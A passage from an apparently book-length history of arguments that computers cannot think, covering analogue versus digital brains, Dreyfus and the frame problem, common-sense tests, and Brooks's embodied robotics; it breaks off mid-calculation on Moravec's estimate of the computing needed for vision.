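Turing accepted nearly all of this. He wrote that the nervous system is "certainly not a discrete-state machine", and he knew that a small error can have large effects. He wrote that moving one electron by a billionth of a centimetre might determine whether an avalanche kills a man a year later.

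He disagreed only with the conclusion. A copy that diverges from the original can still behave like a person. If someone could start the same brain twice, with one electron out of place the second time, the two runs might also diverge, and both would be human.

### Imitating a machine that gets pi slightly wrong

Turing's example was the differential analyser, a calculating machine that works without digits. Its main part is a wheel that stands upright on a spinning disk, like the stylus of a record player, and turns faster the nearer it is to the rim (Haigh, 2023, *Defining Digitalities I*). If the wheel is at distance *x* from the centre while the disk turns through an angle *y*, the wheel's total rotation is proportional to ∫*x* d*y*. An operator could connect several disks with shafts and gears so that their rotations obeyed the same equation as, say, the height and speed of a shell.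 Engineers call such a machine analogue because its parts vary in proportion to the things they represent.

Turing was familiar with analogue machines. According to *Turing's Pre-War Analog Computers*, he worked on two calculating machines before the war, one of which was an analogue device for testing the Riemann hypothesis.

The parts of an analogue machine slip and bend a little, so its answers are slightly wrong, and nobody can say in advance exactly how wrong. Turing supposed that an interrogator asks a differential analyser for the value of pi, which is about 3.1416, and gets a typed reply. A digital computer could pass for the analyser by choosing its own reply at random, with these probabilities:

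| Answer | Probability | Answer × probability |
|---|---|---|
| 3.12 | 0.05 | 0.1560 |
| 3.13 | 0.15 | 0.4695 |
| 3.14 | 0.55 | 1.7270 |
| 3.15 | 0.19 | 0.5985 |
| 3.16 | 0.06 | 0.1896 |
| Total | 1.00 | 3.1406 |

To pass as the analyser, a computer would have to match the whole spread of its answers, not just their average of 3.1406, which is close to pi. Suppose the analyser really does give these answers with these frequencies. It would produce ten 3.14s in a row only about once in 400 tries, so the interrogator could soon identify a computer that always typed 3.14. If the computer types the same answers as the analyser equally often, he cannot tell them apart, because he sees only the typed answers.

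The computer still can't predict which answer the analyser will give each time, and it doesn't reproduce any pattern across successive answers. For example, a slipped wheel might make the analyser type 3.15 five times in a row. If the computer chose each answer independently, it would do this in about one of every 4,000 sets of five answers. To imitate the analyser, it would need probabilities that depend on its earlier answers. This would make the program longer, but a digital computer could still run it.

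The same reasoning applies to a person at a keyboard. In five minutes someone can type only one of a finite number of messages, so the interrogator can detect a continuous change in the brain only if it changes at least one character. Even if the brain is continuous, each possible message has some probability of being typed, and a digital computer could in principle choose among the messages with the same probabilities.

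Turing could make up plausible figures for the analyser because he knew what a slightly wrong value of pi looks like. Nobody in 1950 had comparable knowledge of human conversation. His reply therefore rebuts a supposed proof that the imitation is impossible, but it doesn't help anyone write the program.

### The argument in New York

Neuroscientists had been arguing for years about whether the brain was digital. In 1943 Warren McCulloch, a neurophysiologist, and Walter Pitts, a logician, published a model in which a nerve cell either fires or does not, like a statement that is either true or false. They proved that a network of such cells could compute anything a Turing machine with a finite tape can. In *Why the Mind Is in the Head*, McCulloch called the nervous system "par excellence a logical machine".

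His main opponent was Ralph Gerard, another neurophysiologist. Both belonged to the group that met at the Macy conferences, ten meetings on cybernetics between 1946 and 1953. According to the American Society for Cybernetics' *Summary* of the meetings, Gerard remarked at the first one that the brain's operations are much more analogue than digital. In March 1950 he opened the seventh, in New York, with a paper called *Some of the Problems Concerning Digital Notions in the Central Nervous System*. A lively debate followed, which many of those present found frustrating. The anthropologist Gregory Bateson asked the others to clarify what they meant by "analogue" and "digital". Julian Bigelow, an engineer, pointed out at one of the meetings that nobody can conceive of a digit without a continuous process to mark off. His example, quoted in NeMe's *Digital and Analog*, was the slide rule, which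 has numbers written along a continuous length.

Bateson had reason to ask. According to Haigh, the earliest known use of the pair "analogue" and "digital" for two classes of computer is in a 1942 memo by George Stibitz of Bell Labs on aiming anti-aircraft guns. Lavagnino, in *Digital and Analog Texts*, argues that the words have a sharp meaning only for systems that somebody designed to work in one way or the other, and nobody designed the brain. If so, "Is the brain digital?" may have no definite answer, which would weaken McCulloch's claim as much as Gerard's.

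Gerard was attacking a theory of the brain, so someone could agree with him about nerve cells and still expect a digital computer to hold a conversation, as Turing did. At the 1950 meeting, Gerard also complained that the group had become overconfident and warned against mathematical models that no experiment could check. McCulloch eventually conceded in *Anastomotic Nets Combating Noise* that the assumptions of the 1943 model had proved inadequate, and that physiologists had found nerve cells firing spontaneously in most parts of the mammalian nervous system.

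### Von Neumann's two answers

The mathematician John von Neumann wrote the first description of the modern computer's design in 1945. In a September 1948 lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, he said that living organisms are part digital and part analogue. His example was blood pressure. A nerve signals the pressure in separate impulses, and more impulses make a muscle contract. The contraction then acts on the blood as a continuous physical force, which changes the nerve's signal.

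Von Neumann also granted that a nerve cell, examined closely, is an analogue device. When a stimulus is too weak to make it fire, it responds in proportion to the stimulus. But vacuum tubes, the switches in the computers of the day, also behave this way. He proposed to call a part "all-or-none" if it works that way under normal operating conditions. For the rest of the lecture he treated organisms "as if they were purely digital automata". He said that he was only simplifying the discussion and that it would be absurd to deny the importance of the analogue part.

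(Modern computers are no different underneath. Lavagnino quotes an account of hard disks in which writing a one over a zero leaves something like 0.95, and writing a one over a one leaves 1.05. The drive reads both as one.)

The most useful part of the lecture for judging Turing's opponents is about noise, the random fluctuation in any physical quantity. When an analogue machine multiplies two numbers, noise adds a small unknown error to the product. Von Neumann thought a precision of one part in a thousand was easy for such a machine, one in 100,000 very difficult, and one in a million impossible with the technology of the time. A digital machine needs only about 10 per cent more equipment to go from ten decimal places to eleven.

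This weakens the second step of the objection. A computer does have to round the brain's signals, but it can make the rounding error far smaller than the brain's own noise. A critic would then have to explain why such a small error would prevent thinking when thinking survives the constant, much larger disturbances in nerve cells.

Von Neumann went further in *The Computer and the Brain*, which was unfinished when he died in 1957 and was published the next year. As Lavagnino notes, people usually cite it for the conclusion that the brain mixes digital and analogue signals, though a good part of the book follows that conclusion and reaches a different one. A computer needs high precision because it works through long chains of arithmetic in which errors grow. If each step increases an error by only 5 per cent, 425 steps multiply it by a billion. The brain is reliable although its signals are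 very imprecise, so it can't be calculating this way. Von Neumann concluded that it works statistically, and that its internal logic must differ from that of mathematics.

This objection was a serious warning to anyone who hoped to reproduce thought by programming a computer with formal logic. It is much less of an obstacle to machine intelligence in general, because a digital computer can also run statistical programs. Armer said in 1960 that he was not arguing for a strictly digital approach.

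### What unlimited precision would add

One version of the objection remains. A smoothly varying system might be able to do something that no digital computer can even approximate. In the 1990s Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag showed that this is true of an ideal neural network, in which every signal and connection strength is an exact real number.

If the connection strengths are fractions, their network can compute exactly what a Turing machine can. If they can be any real numbers, it can compute more. A real number can have endless decimals, and these can encode the answers to a question no Turing machine can settle. For instance, the *n*th digit could be 1 if the *n*th computer program eventually stops and 0 if it doesn't. The network reads off the digits one at a time by repeatedly multiplying the number. The connection strength then serves the same purpose as the oracle Turing imagined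 in 1938. Nobody has explained how the right number would get into a brain.

Noise also limits how many decimals the network can read. To read the thousandth, it must hold its signals steady to one part in 10^1000. With the best precision von Neumann allowed for an analogue machine, one part in 100,000, it could read about five. Two papers in *Neural Computation*, both listed in *A Survey on Continuous Time Computations* (2009), contain theorems about the effect of noise. Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen proved in 1998 that even a very small amount of realistic noise reduces such a network to the power of a discrete-state machine. Maass and Sontag proved a year later that with common bell-shaped noise, the network can't do everything such a machine can. For example, after reading a long enough string of symbols, it can't reliably report the first one.

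Research on the ideal case continued. *A Survey on Analog Models of Computation* (2018) lists several papers that claim "super-Turing" power for networks that change over time, and *Refined Kolmogorov Complexity of Analog, Evolving and Stochastic Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) ranks networks by how much information their connection strengths contain. These results depend on exact numbers, so applying them to brains requires a reason to think that nerve cells are unaffected by noise.

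The theorems on noise showed that dropping the objection was reasonable, but they came far too late to explain why it disappeared. It seems to have faded between about 1960 and the 1970s, and by Haigh's account companies were still selling analogue computers in the 1970s. Turing and von Neumann had already published good replies, but someone persuaded by them would have gone on believing, as both men did, that the brain is partly analogue. Lavagnino describes how the digital computer became an almost inescapable model of the mind, although careful study had suggested that the brain uses both kinds of signal. Kline (2019), in *Inventing an analog past and a digital future in computing*, likewise asks why engineers ignored the complaints of 1950 that the terms "analogue" and "digital" were vague and not true opposites. The objection probably disappeared mainly because digital hardware was cheap,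 and otherwise out of habit.

### Hinton changes sides

The contrast between brains and computers came up again as a question of power consumption. Von Neumann had pointed out in 1948 that ENIAC, one of the largest computers of the time, used 150 kilowatts, and he later estimated that the brain used about 10 watts. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, returned to the comparison in *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (December 2022).

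An ordinary computer program can run on any number of machines, so what it has learned survives when any one of them fails. Hinton called this a kind of immortality, but thought it expensive because every machine must follow the same instructions exactly. He proposed cheap analogue hardware that uses very little power. No two pieces would be quite alike, and each would learn connection strengths suited to its own physical properties. He called this "mortal computation" because the knowledge would be lost when the hardware failed. The usual method of training neural networks needs an exact description of the calculation the network carries out, which isn't available for such hardware, so Hinton was partly looking for another method.

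Within months Hinton had changed his mind. When he left Google in the spring of 2023, he said that digital intelligence might be superior to biological intelligence, mainly because it can be copied. A thousand copies of a digital network can each be trained on different data and then average the changes in their connection strengths, so every copy gains what all of them learned. People have to explain things to each other in sentences, which carry far less information. Mortal hardware can't share learning by copying either, because connection strengths that suit one piece of hardware are wrong for the next.

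The new language models prompted this, not a discovery about nerve cells. Hinton was struck by how much they knew with perhaps a trillion connections, compared with the brain's hundred trillion. His argument shows that digital networks have a great advantage in sharing knowledge, but not that one network learns more than one brain from the same experience. He was still making the case in July 2025, at a conference in Shanghai. He had come to fear computers for the same property that Jefferson's side had held against them, that they deal only in exact and separate values.

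The makers of brain-like chips mostly promise to save energy and time, and do not claim that digital machines cannot think. Some of these chips are themselves digital, including Intel's Loihi 2, whose units send each other spikes as nerve cells do. In October 2025 Zhong Sun and colleagues at Peking University reported in *Nature Electronics* that an analogue system had solved matrix equations to a precision of 24 binary digits, or about one part in 17 million, which is far more precise than von Neumann thought possible. Each memory cell in their chips stored one of eight levels, and the system reached this precision by repeatedly correcting a rough answer. They estimated that the method could offer a thousand times the throughput of the best digital processors and a hundred times the energy efficiency, though their experiment used only 16-by-16 matrices.

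## No set of rules can cover human conduct

A computer precise enough to copy the brain's signals would still need a program. The argument from informality of behaviour, the eighth on Turing's list, is that nobody could write one, because no set of rules can cover what a person should do in every situation. In Turing's example, drivers stop at red traffic lights and go at green, but a fault might make both lights show at once. A driver may decide it is safest to stop, and stopping may then cause further difficulty. Turing agreed that it seems impossible to provide rules for every eventuality, even those arising from traffic lights.

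### What Turing's reply leaves standing

Some people concluded from this that human beings are not machines. Turing thought their argument ran roughly like this:

1. A person who regulated his life by a definite set of rules would be no better than a machine.
2. There are no such rules.
3. So people are not machines.

The conclusion doesn't follow. Every poodle is a dog, but an animal that isn't a poodle may still be another breed of dog. Likewise, something without a rule book may still be another kind of machine.

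Turing suspected that people were confusing rules of conduct with laws of behaviour. A rule of conduct, such as stopping at a red light, is something a person can know and act on. A law of behaviour is a law of nature applied to the human body, such as Turing's "if you pinch him he will squeak". Turing accepted the argument's logic if it was about laws of behaviour, because he believed that such laws govern every machine and that anything they govern is a machine of some sort. But its second premise would then be that no complete laws of human behaviour exist, which nobody knows. People can look for such laws only by observation, and they could never say they had searched enough to rule them out.

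Turing supported this with a small program on the Manchester computer. It used 1,000 units of storage and, given a sixteen-figure number, replied with another within two seconds. Although the machine followed exact laws, Turing defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the answer to a new number.

So people may well be machines, but it could still be impossible for a programmer to write down rules for behaving like a person. Turing's plan to teach a child machine avoided this difficulty. Most of the researchers who founded AI over the next decade faced it because they chose symbolic AI, in which programmers write knowledge and rules explicitly into a program.

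### The box in the pen

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel was one of the first to say so. Bar-Hillel (1960) recalled in *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* that in 1952 he was probably the only person in the world who spent more than half his time on machine translation. By the end of 1958, the field employed the equivalent of 200 to 250 full-time workers and spent about three million dollars a year. He was more a critic than a builder, and Hutchins, a historian of the field, quotes him admitting that he never wrote a translation program.

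Many machine translation groups hoped for fully automatic translation as good as a qualified translator's. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1960) argued against them using the sentence "The box was in the pen", from a story about a boy looking for his toy box. "Pen" can mean a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play, and a translator into most languages has to choose between them. Readers choose the enclosure at once because they know roughly how big toy boxes, writing pens and playpens are. Bar-Hillel claimed that no existing or imaginable program would enable a computer to do the same.

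The mathematician Warren Weaver suggested in 1949 that a machine could settle the meaning of a word by looking at enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel replied that this works for intelligent readers, who bring their own knowledge to the text. For a machine, the nearby words can be misleading. A program that associates pens with ink will correctly translate "The pen was in the inkstand" but mistranslate "The inkstand was in the pen".

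His colleagues first suggested giving the machine the missing knowledge. He answered that it would need a universal encyclopedia, an idea he called "utterly chimerical", because the facts people know are in a sense infinite. Someone who knows there are eight chairs in a room also knows there are more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end.

Bar-Hillel's chair example is weak, because a program that can compare two numbers can work out all of those facts without storing them. He more or less granted this. His better point was that nobody had seriously proposed how to get a machine to make the right inference when a person would make it.

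Margaret Masterman, who led a language research group in Cambridge, had already replied to an earlier version of Bar-Hillel's report. In *Fictitious Sentences in Language*, Masterman (1959) complained that he had made up a trick sentence that English speakers don't understand either. Ellis (1959), in *Human Translateability Test*, read the sentence to eight people, who were puzzled. One asked if it meant a pig-pen, and another suggested a penitentiary. But Ellis read them the toy box story only afterwards, and Bar-Hillel's claim was about the sentence in the context of that story. Masterman thought that a thesaurus that grouped words by meaning would solve the problem. Still, she offered a harder example, the opening paragraph of Caesar's *Gallic War*, and believed that no existing program could translate it.

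### Everything that stays the same

John McCarthy, a founder of AI, wanted to give a computer common sense by writing facts in formal logic. In 1958 he described a program that would work out that, to get from a desk to an airport, one should walk to the car and then drive. Bar-Hillel, who was in the audience, called the idea half-baked. He asked why one shouldn't call a taxi instead, and how the machine would pick the relevant facts out of the millions it had stored. McCarthy answered that the real difficulties would already appear in small examples, and that solving them there would make larger examples easy.

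He was right that they would appear. In 1969 he and Patrick Hayes tried to prove in logic that one person could telephone another. Suppose that Pat wants to call Kim, and that a program has these statements:

- At the start, Pat has a telephone and Kim is at home.
- After looking up Kim's number, Pat knows it.
- If Pat knows the number and has a telephone, and Kim is at home, then dialling puts them in conversation.

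The program can't conclude that the plan will work. Its first statement is about the start, but Pat dials later, after looking up the number. Nothing in the list rules out that looking up a number makes telephones vanish. Someone has to add that Pat still has the telephone afterwards, and that Kim is still at home. With a third action, the full list looks like this:

| Fact | Look up the number | Dial | Hang up |
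|---|---|---|---|
| Pat has a telephone | no change | no change | no change |
| Kim is at home | no change | no change | no change |
| Pat knows the number | becomes true | no change | no change |
| Pat and Kim are talking | no change | becomes true | becomes false |

Each of the twelve entries pairs an action with a fact. Three record a change and nine record none. With 100 actions and 1,000 facts there are 100,000 entries, and if each action changes five facts, 99,500 of them record no change. McCarthy and Hayes called the need to state everything an action leaves unchanged the frame problem.

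Logicians found ways to shorten the list. In 1991 Raymond Reiter showed that in many cases one statement per fact is enough, if it names every action that can change that fact. For example, Pat has a telephone after an action if he has just picked one up, or if he already had one and has not just given it away.

This doesn't help with exceptions that nobody has thought of, the problem Turing had illustrated with traffic lights. McCarthy and Hayes met it when they tried to write the rules themselves. They noted that the page might be missing from the telephone book, someone might have inked out the number, or Kim might suddenly fall ill, and that the list could go on indefinitely. They suggested letting the program conclude that things would go as normal unless it knew of a reason they wouldn't, but warned that the idea was tentative and might prove useless.

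### Dreyfus's case against digital computers

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), turned such difficulties into a general argument. His brother Stuart worked at the RAND Corporation, and according to Brey (2001), RAND recruited him through Stuart to evaluate the work of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of AI's founders. Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, saw the same pattern in game playing, problem solving and translation, early success and then unexpected difficulty. Pattern recognition had been hard from the start. He explained the difficulties by three things that he thought people could do and digital computers could not:

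- People take in a great deal at the fringe of consciousness. A chess player notices that a rook is undefended without checking every piece in turn, and only then starts counting out moves. (Dreyfus quoted Polanyi on this, the probable source of the objection in Turing's paper.)
- They see what is essential to a problem. A program would need a second program to tell it what matters, and that program would need a third.
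- They tolerate ambiguity, making a word only as precise as the occasion requires. A computer would have to fix the meaning of every word in a passage before it could fix the meaning of any.

His example of the first was betting on horses. A machine might bet well using a horse's age, jockey and past results. But the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may have just had a fight with the owner. The machine will never finish if it checks every such possibility, and if it leaves some out, it will sometimes do worse than an intelligent person.

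Dreyfus then sorted intelligent activities into four areas:

| Area | Examples | Can a digital computer do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Simple association | Word-by-word dictionary, memory games | Yes |
| Non-formal | Riddles, translation, recognising distorted patterns | No |
| Simple formal | Noughts and crosses, draughts, simple logic | Yes |
| Complex formal | Chess, Go, harder mathematics | Only to a small extent |

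Dreyfus argued that major progress in non-formal and complex formal activities would have to wait for a different sort of computer, whose only prototype was the brain. Shannon had wondered whether someone could design a computer that worked naturally with patterns, concepts and vague similarities. Dreyfus contended that such a machine could not be digital.

Dreyfus (1972), in *What Computers Can't Do*, traced the faith in rules back to Socrates, who asked for a standard for recognising every pious act, and to Leibniz, who hoped to settle disputes by calculation. Dreyfus attacked four assumptions behind AI: that the brain works like a set of digital switches, that the mind applies rules to pieces of information, that people can formalise all knowledge, and that the world consists of separate facts. He avoided the mistake that Turing had pointed out, because he allowed that someone might build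 an artificial person from parts sufficiently like ours and denied only that a digital computer would be enough.

### Papert's reply

In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), Seymour Papert, a mathematician who worked on AI at MIT, angrily accused Dreyfus of getting nearly all his facts wrong. For instance, Dreyfus had written that in draughts one can explore all possibilities as many as twenty moves ahead. Papert took the average number of legal moves to be seven, so looking twenty moves ahead would take about 2,500 years at one position per microsecond.

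He also named two fallacies, one of which was the "superhuman human fallacy", the mistake of comparing machines with people who never miss anything. Most people at the racetrack don't know about the horse's allergy either, so the example doesn't distinguish them from a machine. This argument seems to me unanswerable for the racetrack example.

The other was the "unthinkable fallacy", which treats a procedure as impossible because one can't think how to carry it out. Dreyfus believed that a program would get stuck in a loop if every word depended on every other. Papert replied with a pair of equations, x + y = 101 and x − y = 99. In each equation, x and y depend on each other, but adding the equations gives 2x = 200, so x is 100 and y is 1.

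This shows that mutual dependence need not defeat a computer. But someone had to supply the equations, and in 1968 nobody knew the equations for a conversation. Papert admitted that ambiguity was a serious practical problem in speech, vision and language. He believed that intelligence came from a large amount of knowledge, and that the main obstacles were shortages of money and talented people.

In 1984 Douglas Lenat began testing something like that belief with Cyc, a project to write down common sense by hand. It was close to the encyclopedia that Bar-Hillel had called chimerical. Over almost four decades his team wrote tens of millions of statements. The system had some commercial uses but never came near holding an ordinary conversation.

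### Scoring the forecasts

Dreyfus's most famous forecast may have been only a description of the programs of its time. He wrote that no chess program could play "even amateur chess", and emphasized that a program by Newell, Simon and a colleague had lost to a ten-year-old. Papert then arranged for him to play a new program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, and it beat him soundly. When a newsletter printed the game beside his remark, Dreyfus protested that he had been stating a fact about existing programs. That is a fair reading of the sentence, but he had used the fact as evidence that computers were near the limit of what they could do.

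His other claims are easier to score:

| Dreyfus's claim | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Simon's 1957 forecast of a computer chess champion within ten years was far too optimistic | Right. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 |
| A chess player with a machine to count out moves would be formidable | Right. Such teams beat strong programs in the 2000s |
| Digital computers will make little progress at chess and Go | Wrong |
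| No digital computer will translate well or recognise varied patterns | Wrong. Neural networks do both |
| A machine scanning two equal lines with arrowheads will not suffer the human illusion that one is longer | Wrong already. Papert knew of programs that did |

The claim that AI had stagnated gained more support than Papert expected. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, Dreyfus cited the British mathematician James Lighthill, who had reviewed the field for a research council. Lighthill found work on specialised programs somewhat encouraging but work on general-purpose problem solvers wholly discouraging.

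Chess also gives some support to Dreyfus's account of how people think. Deep Blue counted out about 200 million positions a second. But in 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero beat one of the best conventional programs while examining roughly a thousandth as many positions per second. Its neural network picked out promising moves, and a search then counted them out. Dreyfus had described much the same two processes in a human player, but he wrongly thought that a digital computer could do only the counting out.

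### Winograd changes his mind

Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU, finished at MIT around 1970, was probably symbolic AI's best answer to Dreyfus. It held typed conversations about a simulated table of coloured blocks. It could find a block taller than the one it was holding on request, work out what the word "it" referred to, and explain why it had moved something. But its world contained only a few kinds of object, and Winograd had anticipated nearly everything that could matter in it. He and others found no way to extend the method to ordinary life.

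Winograd then came across Dreyfus's criticism and began working with Fernando Flores, a former Chilean minister. In 1986 they published a book against the idea that understanding consists of manipulating representations by rules. In his essay *Thinking machines*, Winograd wrote that he had come to see more truth in the criticisms of AI than in the enthusiastic predictions. He compared the intelligence of rule-based programs to a bureaucracy. The comparison is apt because an official with a rule book handles routine cases well but is helpless when the rules do not cover a case.

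Unlike Dreyfus, he had built one of the field's most admired programs, so nobody could blame his doubts on ignorance of programming. He had no new theorem or experiment, but he had spent years failing to extend a method, and that was also evidence.

### How learned systems went round the objection

The systems that now translate Bar-Hillel's sentence correctly do not contain the encyclopedia he had in mind. A language model starts with random connection strengths. During training it predicts the next word of a text an enormous number of times, and the training program adjusts the strengths to make the correct words a little more likely. Nobody tells the model how big a toy box is, but stories about children and playpens continue differently from stories about ink, and the model predicts better if its connection strengths reflect the difference.

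The engineers still write rules for the arithmetic, such as how to multiply the numbers and how to adjust them after an error, but none of these rules covers what to do at a traffic light. In Turing's terms, the finished model has complete laws of behaviour but no book of rules of conduct. Since it is undoubtedly a machine, it is a working counterexample to the argument he criticised.

Researchers stopped needing to write rules for human conduct, which doesn't show that anyone can write them. The original observation is as true as it was in 1950. Researchers also lost the ability to look up in advance how a rule book treats an odd case. In 1960, Bar-Hillel had warned against machine translations that read smoothly but are sometimes wrong, because the reader can't tell which sentences to distrust. People now often make the same complaint about language models.

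### Testing common sense

In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test based on sentences of a kind that Winograd had used in his work on SHRDLU. Each question comes in two versions that differ by a word or so:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big. What is too big?
- The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too small. What is too small?

The answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase, although the grammar stays the same. As with the box and the pen, the reader has to know something about sizes. Levesque and his colleagues called these questions Winograd schemas and tried to choose ones that a program could not answer by counting which words often appear together.

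At a contest in 2016, the best program got 58 per cent right, when guessing would have got about 45. Nobody came near the 90 per cent needed for the $25,000 prize. Three years later, a neural network trained on a large collection of similar sentences reached 90 per cent on the standard set. Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who had helped to develop the test, later joined colleagues in declaring it defeated, but they did not accept that the winning systems had common sense. The test rested on the assumption that only common sense could produce the right answers, which turned out to be doubtful.

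Newer tests use odd situations that the training text is less likely to cover. SimpleBench has about 200 trick questions on everyday matters, such as what happens to objects when someone moves them. Nine people averaged 84 per cent. The best model scored 42 per cent in late 2024, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 76 per cent in November 2025.

In February 2026 a simpler question amused many people: the car wash is 50 metres away, so should I walk or drive there to wash my car? The software company Opper put it to 53 models, and most recommended walking, even though the car has to be there to be washed. A few models answered correctly ten times out of ten. Only about seven in ten people answered correctly when asked once, a reminder of Papert's superhuman human.

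Turing's example of a faulty traffic light came up in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dead light as a four-way stop, and the company reported that they had crossed more than 7,000 such junctions that day. But the cars sometimes stop and request confirmation from a human employee. So many did this at once that replies were slow, and much as Turing expected, the decision to stop caused a further difficulty, because the waiting cars added to the traffic jams.

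### Was Dreyfus right?

In his preface to Dreyfus's 1972 book, the computer scientist Anthony Oettinger wrote that evidence from AI might one day corroborate or destroy the book's position. Plenty of evidence has accumulated in the half century since, but people can still interpret it as supporting or refuting Dreyfus.

The case for Dreyfus is that he identified the right fault in symbolic AI when its leaders were forecasting quick success. He said that people learn non-formal activities from examples and carry them out without consulting rules. The programs that finally mastered translation and pattern recognition also learned from examples. A language model uses the whole passage to interpret each word without first listing the facts that might be relevant, which is close to what he meant by the fringe of consciousness. The people who told him that their methods needed only more facts and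 better rules were wrong.

The case against Dreyfus is that he drew a conclusion about digital computers. He wrote "None" in the column of his 1965 table for the kinds of program that could handle non-formal activities. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books took his 1972 book to argue, on general philosophical grounds, that the whole aim was impossible except perhaps for some very narrow problems. Wollowski (2024), in *Alchemy and AI*, reviewed the four fields in which Dreyfus had found stagnation and judged that neural networks, which run on digital computers, now outperformed people in all of them except problem solving. The mathematical results of 2026 have removed much of the reason for that exception.

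Much of what Dreyfus wrote about digital computers fits programs that apply explicit rules to symbols, and his defenders can say that this is what he meant by "digital computer". But he also dismissed as rigid enumeration a pattern-recognition program that generated and evaluated its own features. And he overlooked that the computer Shannon suggested, one that works with patterns and vague similarities, need not be a new kind of hardware. Computers are universal, so an ordinary one can run a program that behaves the same way.

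I think Hubert Dreyfus was right about the limits of rule-based programming but wrong about what machines could do. His weakest argument is the one from the infinity of facts, since it would apply to any finite device, including a neural network and very probably a brain. In their 1988 essay *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus were much more sympathetic to neural networks, which they treated as a rival to symbolic AI. But they doubted that a network would generalise as people do unless it shared human needs and had something like a human body.

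## A mind needs a body

The Dreyfus brothers' doubt about networks without human bodies is a form of the objection that a mind needs a body. Turing left this objection off his list, but he had considered it. In 1948 he believed that the surest way to make a thinking machine was to give it a body.

### A robot in the countryside

In his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*, Turing imagined replacing every part of a man with machinery. The machine would have television cameras, microphones, loudspeakers, wheels and an electronic brain, which might have to stay in one place and control the body from a distance. To find things out for itself, the machine would have to roam the countryside, which Turing thought would seriously endanger ordinary citizens. Even then it would have no contact with "food, sex, sport and many other things".

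Turing thought this method too slow and impracticable. He proposed starting with a brain with little or no body, and giving it work that needs little contact with the world, such as chess, bridge and cryptography. Learning languages would be more impressive, because it is the most human of these activities, but he feared that it depended "rather too much on sense organs and locomotion to be feasible". He guessed poorly, since the language model GPT-3, trained only on text, wrote fluent English in 2020.

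By 1950 Turing was less worried about bodies. His child machine would have no legs and might have no eyes. He thought this need not matter much, because Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing in infancy, had shown that education is possible if teacher and pupil have some way to communicate in both directions. He also wanted someone to try giving a machine "the best sense organs that money can buy", then pointing things out to it and naming them.

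Keller is weaker evidence than Turing suggested. Her teacher, Anne Sullivan, spelled words into her hand, and Keller understood the word for water while water from a pump ran over her other hand. She lacked two senses, but she could still touch, taste, smell and move. Her case shows that a mind can develop without sight and hearing, but not that it can develop without any senses.

People who say that a mind needs a body may mean quite different things:

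- Intelligence requires acting in the world and dealing with the results.
- Words mean nothing to a machine without grounding, a connection between each word and the thing it stands for.
- Building robots is the best way to do research on intelligence, whether or not a mind could exist without a body.

Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the others. A camera fixed to a wall might ground the word "cat" without being able to act. According to *Issues in Grounded Cognition and How to Solve Them*, a review of research on how concepts get their meaning, grounding can come from the situation and from regularities in the environment, such as gravity always pulling downwards, as well as from the body. In 1948 Turing thought robots were the surest route to machine intelligence, but not the only one.

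### Brooks builds from the bottom up

Rodney Brooks made the best-known case for acting in the world in a series of papers from 1986 to 1991, including "Elephants Don't Play Chess" and "Intelligence without Representation". His argument went roughly like this:

1. Evolution took about three billion years to get from single cells to insects. People have had writing for only about five thousand years.
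2. The hard part of intelligence is therefore probably sensing, moving and surviving in a changing world. Reasoning and language should be fairly simple to add afterwards.
3. AI researchers had skipped the hard part. They reduced each problem to a few tidy symbols before a program ever saw it, and deciding what to leave out was most of the work.
4. Researchers should instead build complete creatures that cope with real surroundings, starting with very simple ones.

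Earlier robots had mostly built an internal model of the room, planned a route through the model and then moved. Brooks thought the model was the bottleneck. His first robot of the new kind, Allen, had a ring of sonar sensors and three layers of control:

| Layer | What it did |
|---|---|
| Avoid (lowest) | Stopped if something was directly ahead, and moved away from anything close |
| Wander | Chose a new random direction every ten seconds or so |
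| Explore (highest) | Looked for distant open space and headed towards it |

All three layers ran at once, each with its own path from sensors to motors. A higher layer could override some of the signals in the one below, but the lower layer kept working. While the top layer steered Allen to the far end of a room, the bottom layer still made it swerve round anyone who stepped in the way. Allen did not need to update a map when someone moved a chair, because, as Brooks put it, "the world is its own best model". A later robot, Herbert, wandered round the laboratory's offices collecting empty drinks cans.

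These robots were good evidence that a machine can get around competently without a detailed internal model, but the argument also depends on reasoning being easy to add, and they gave no evidence of that. The length of time evolution took is also weak evidence, since evolution was not directed at producing reasoning. In his 1991 reply, "Today the Earwig, Tomorrow Man?", the philosopher David Kirsh doubted that reactive layers would ever manage tasks that require thinking about things that aren't present.

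Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist, made a different objection in 1993 in "Intelligence without Robots". He agreed that a program should act in a real, changing environment, but pointed out that a computer's operating system is one. A program that finds files and sends messages there has to deal with the consequences of its actions, without the expense of building a robot.

Brooks's group began building a humanoid robot called Cog in 1993. Cog never came close to a child's intelligence, and the project ended about ten years later. His company iRobot had much more success with a robot vacuum cleaner.

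### Why seeing is harder than chess

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, also reasoned from evolution but reached a more modest conclusion. He wrote in 1988 that it is comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests, and difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. He knew this difficulty from his own work. In 1979 his robot, the Stanford Cart, took about five hours to cross a room full of chairs, because it stopped for ten minutes or more after each metre to process the images from its camera.

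Moravec later estimated how much computing sight requires. The retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A vision program needed about 100 instructions for each detection:

1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 10^9 instructions a second

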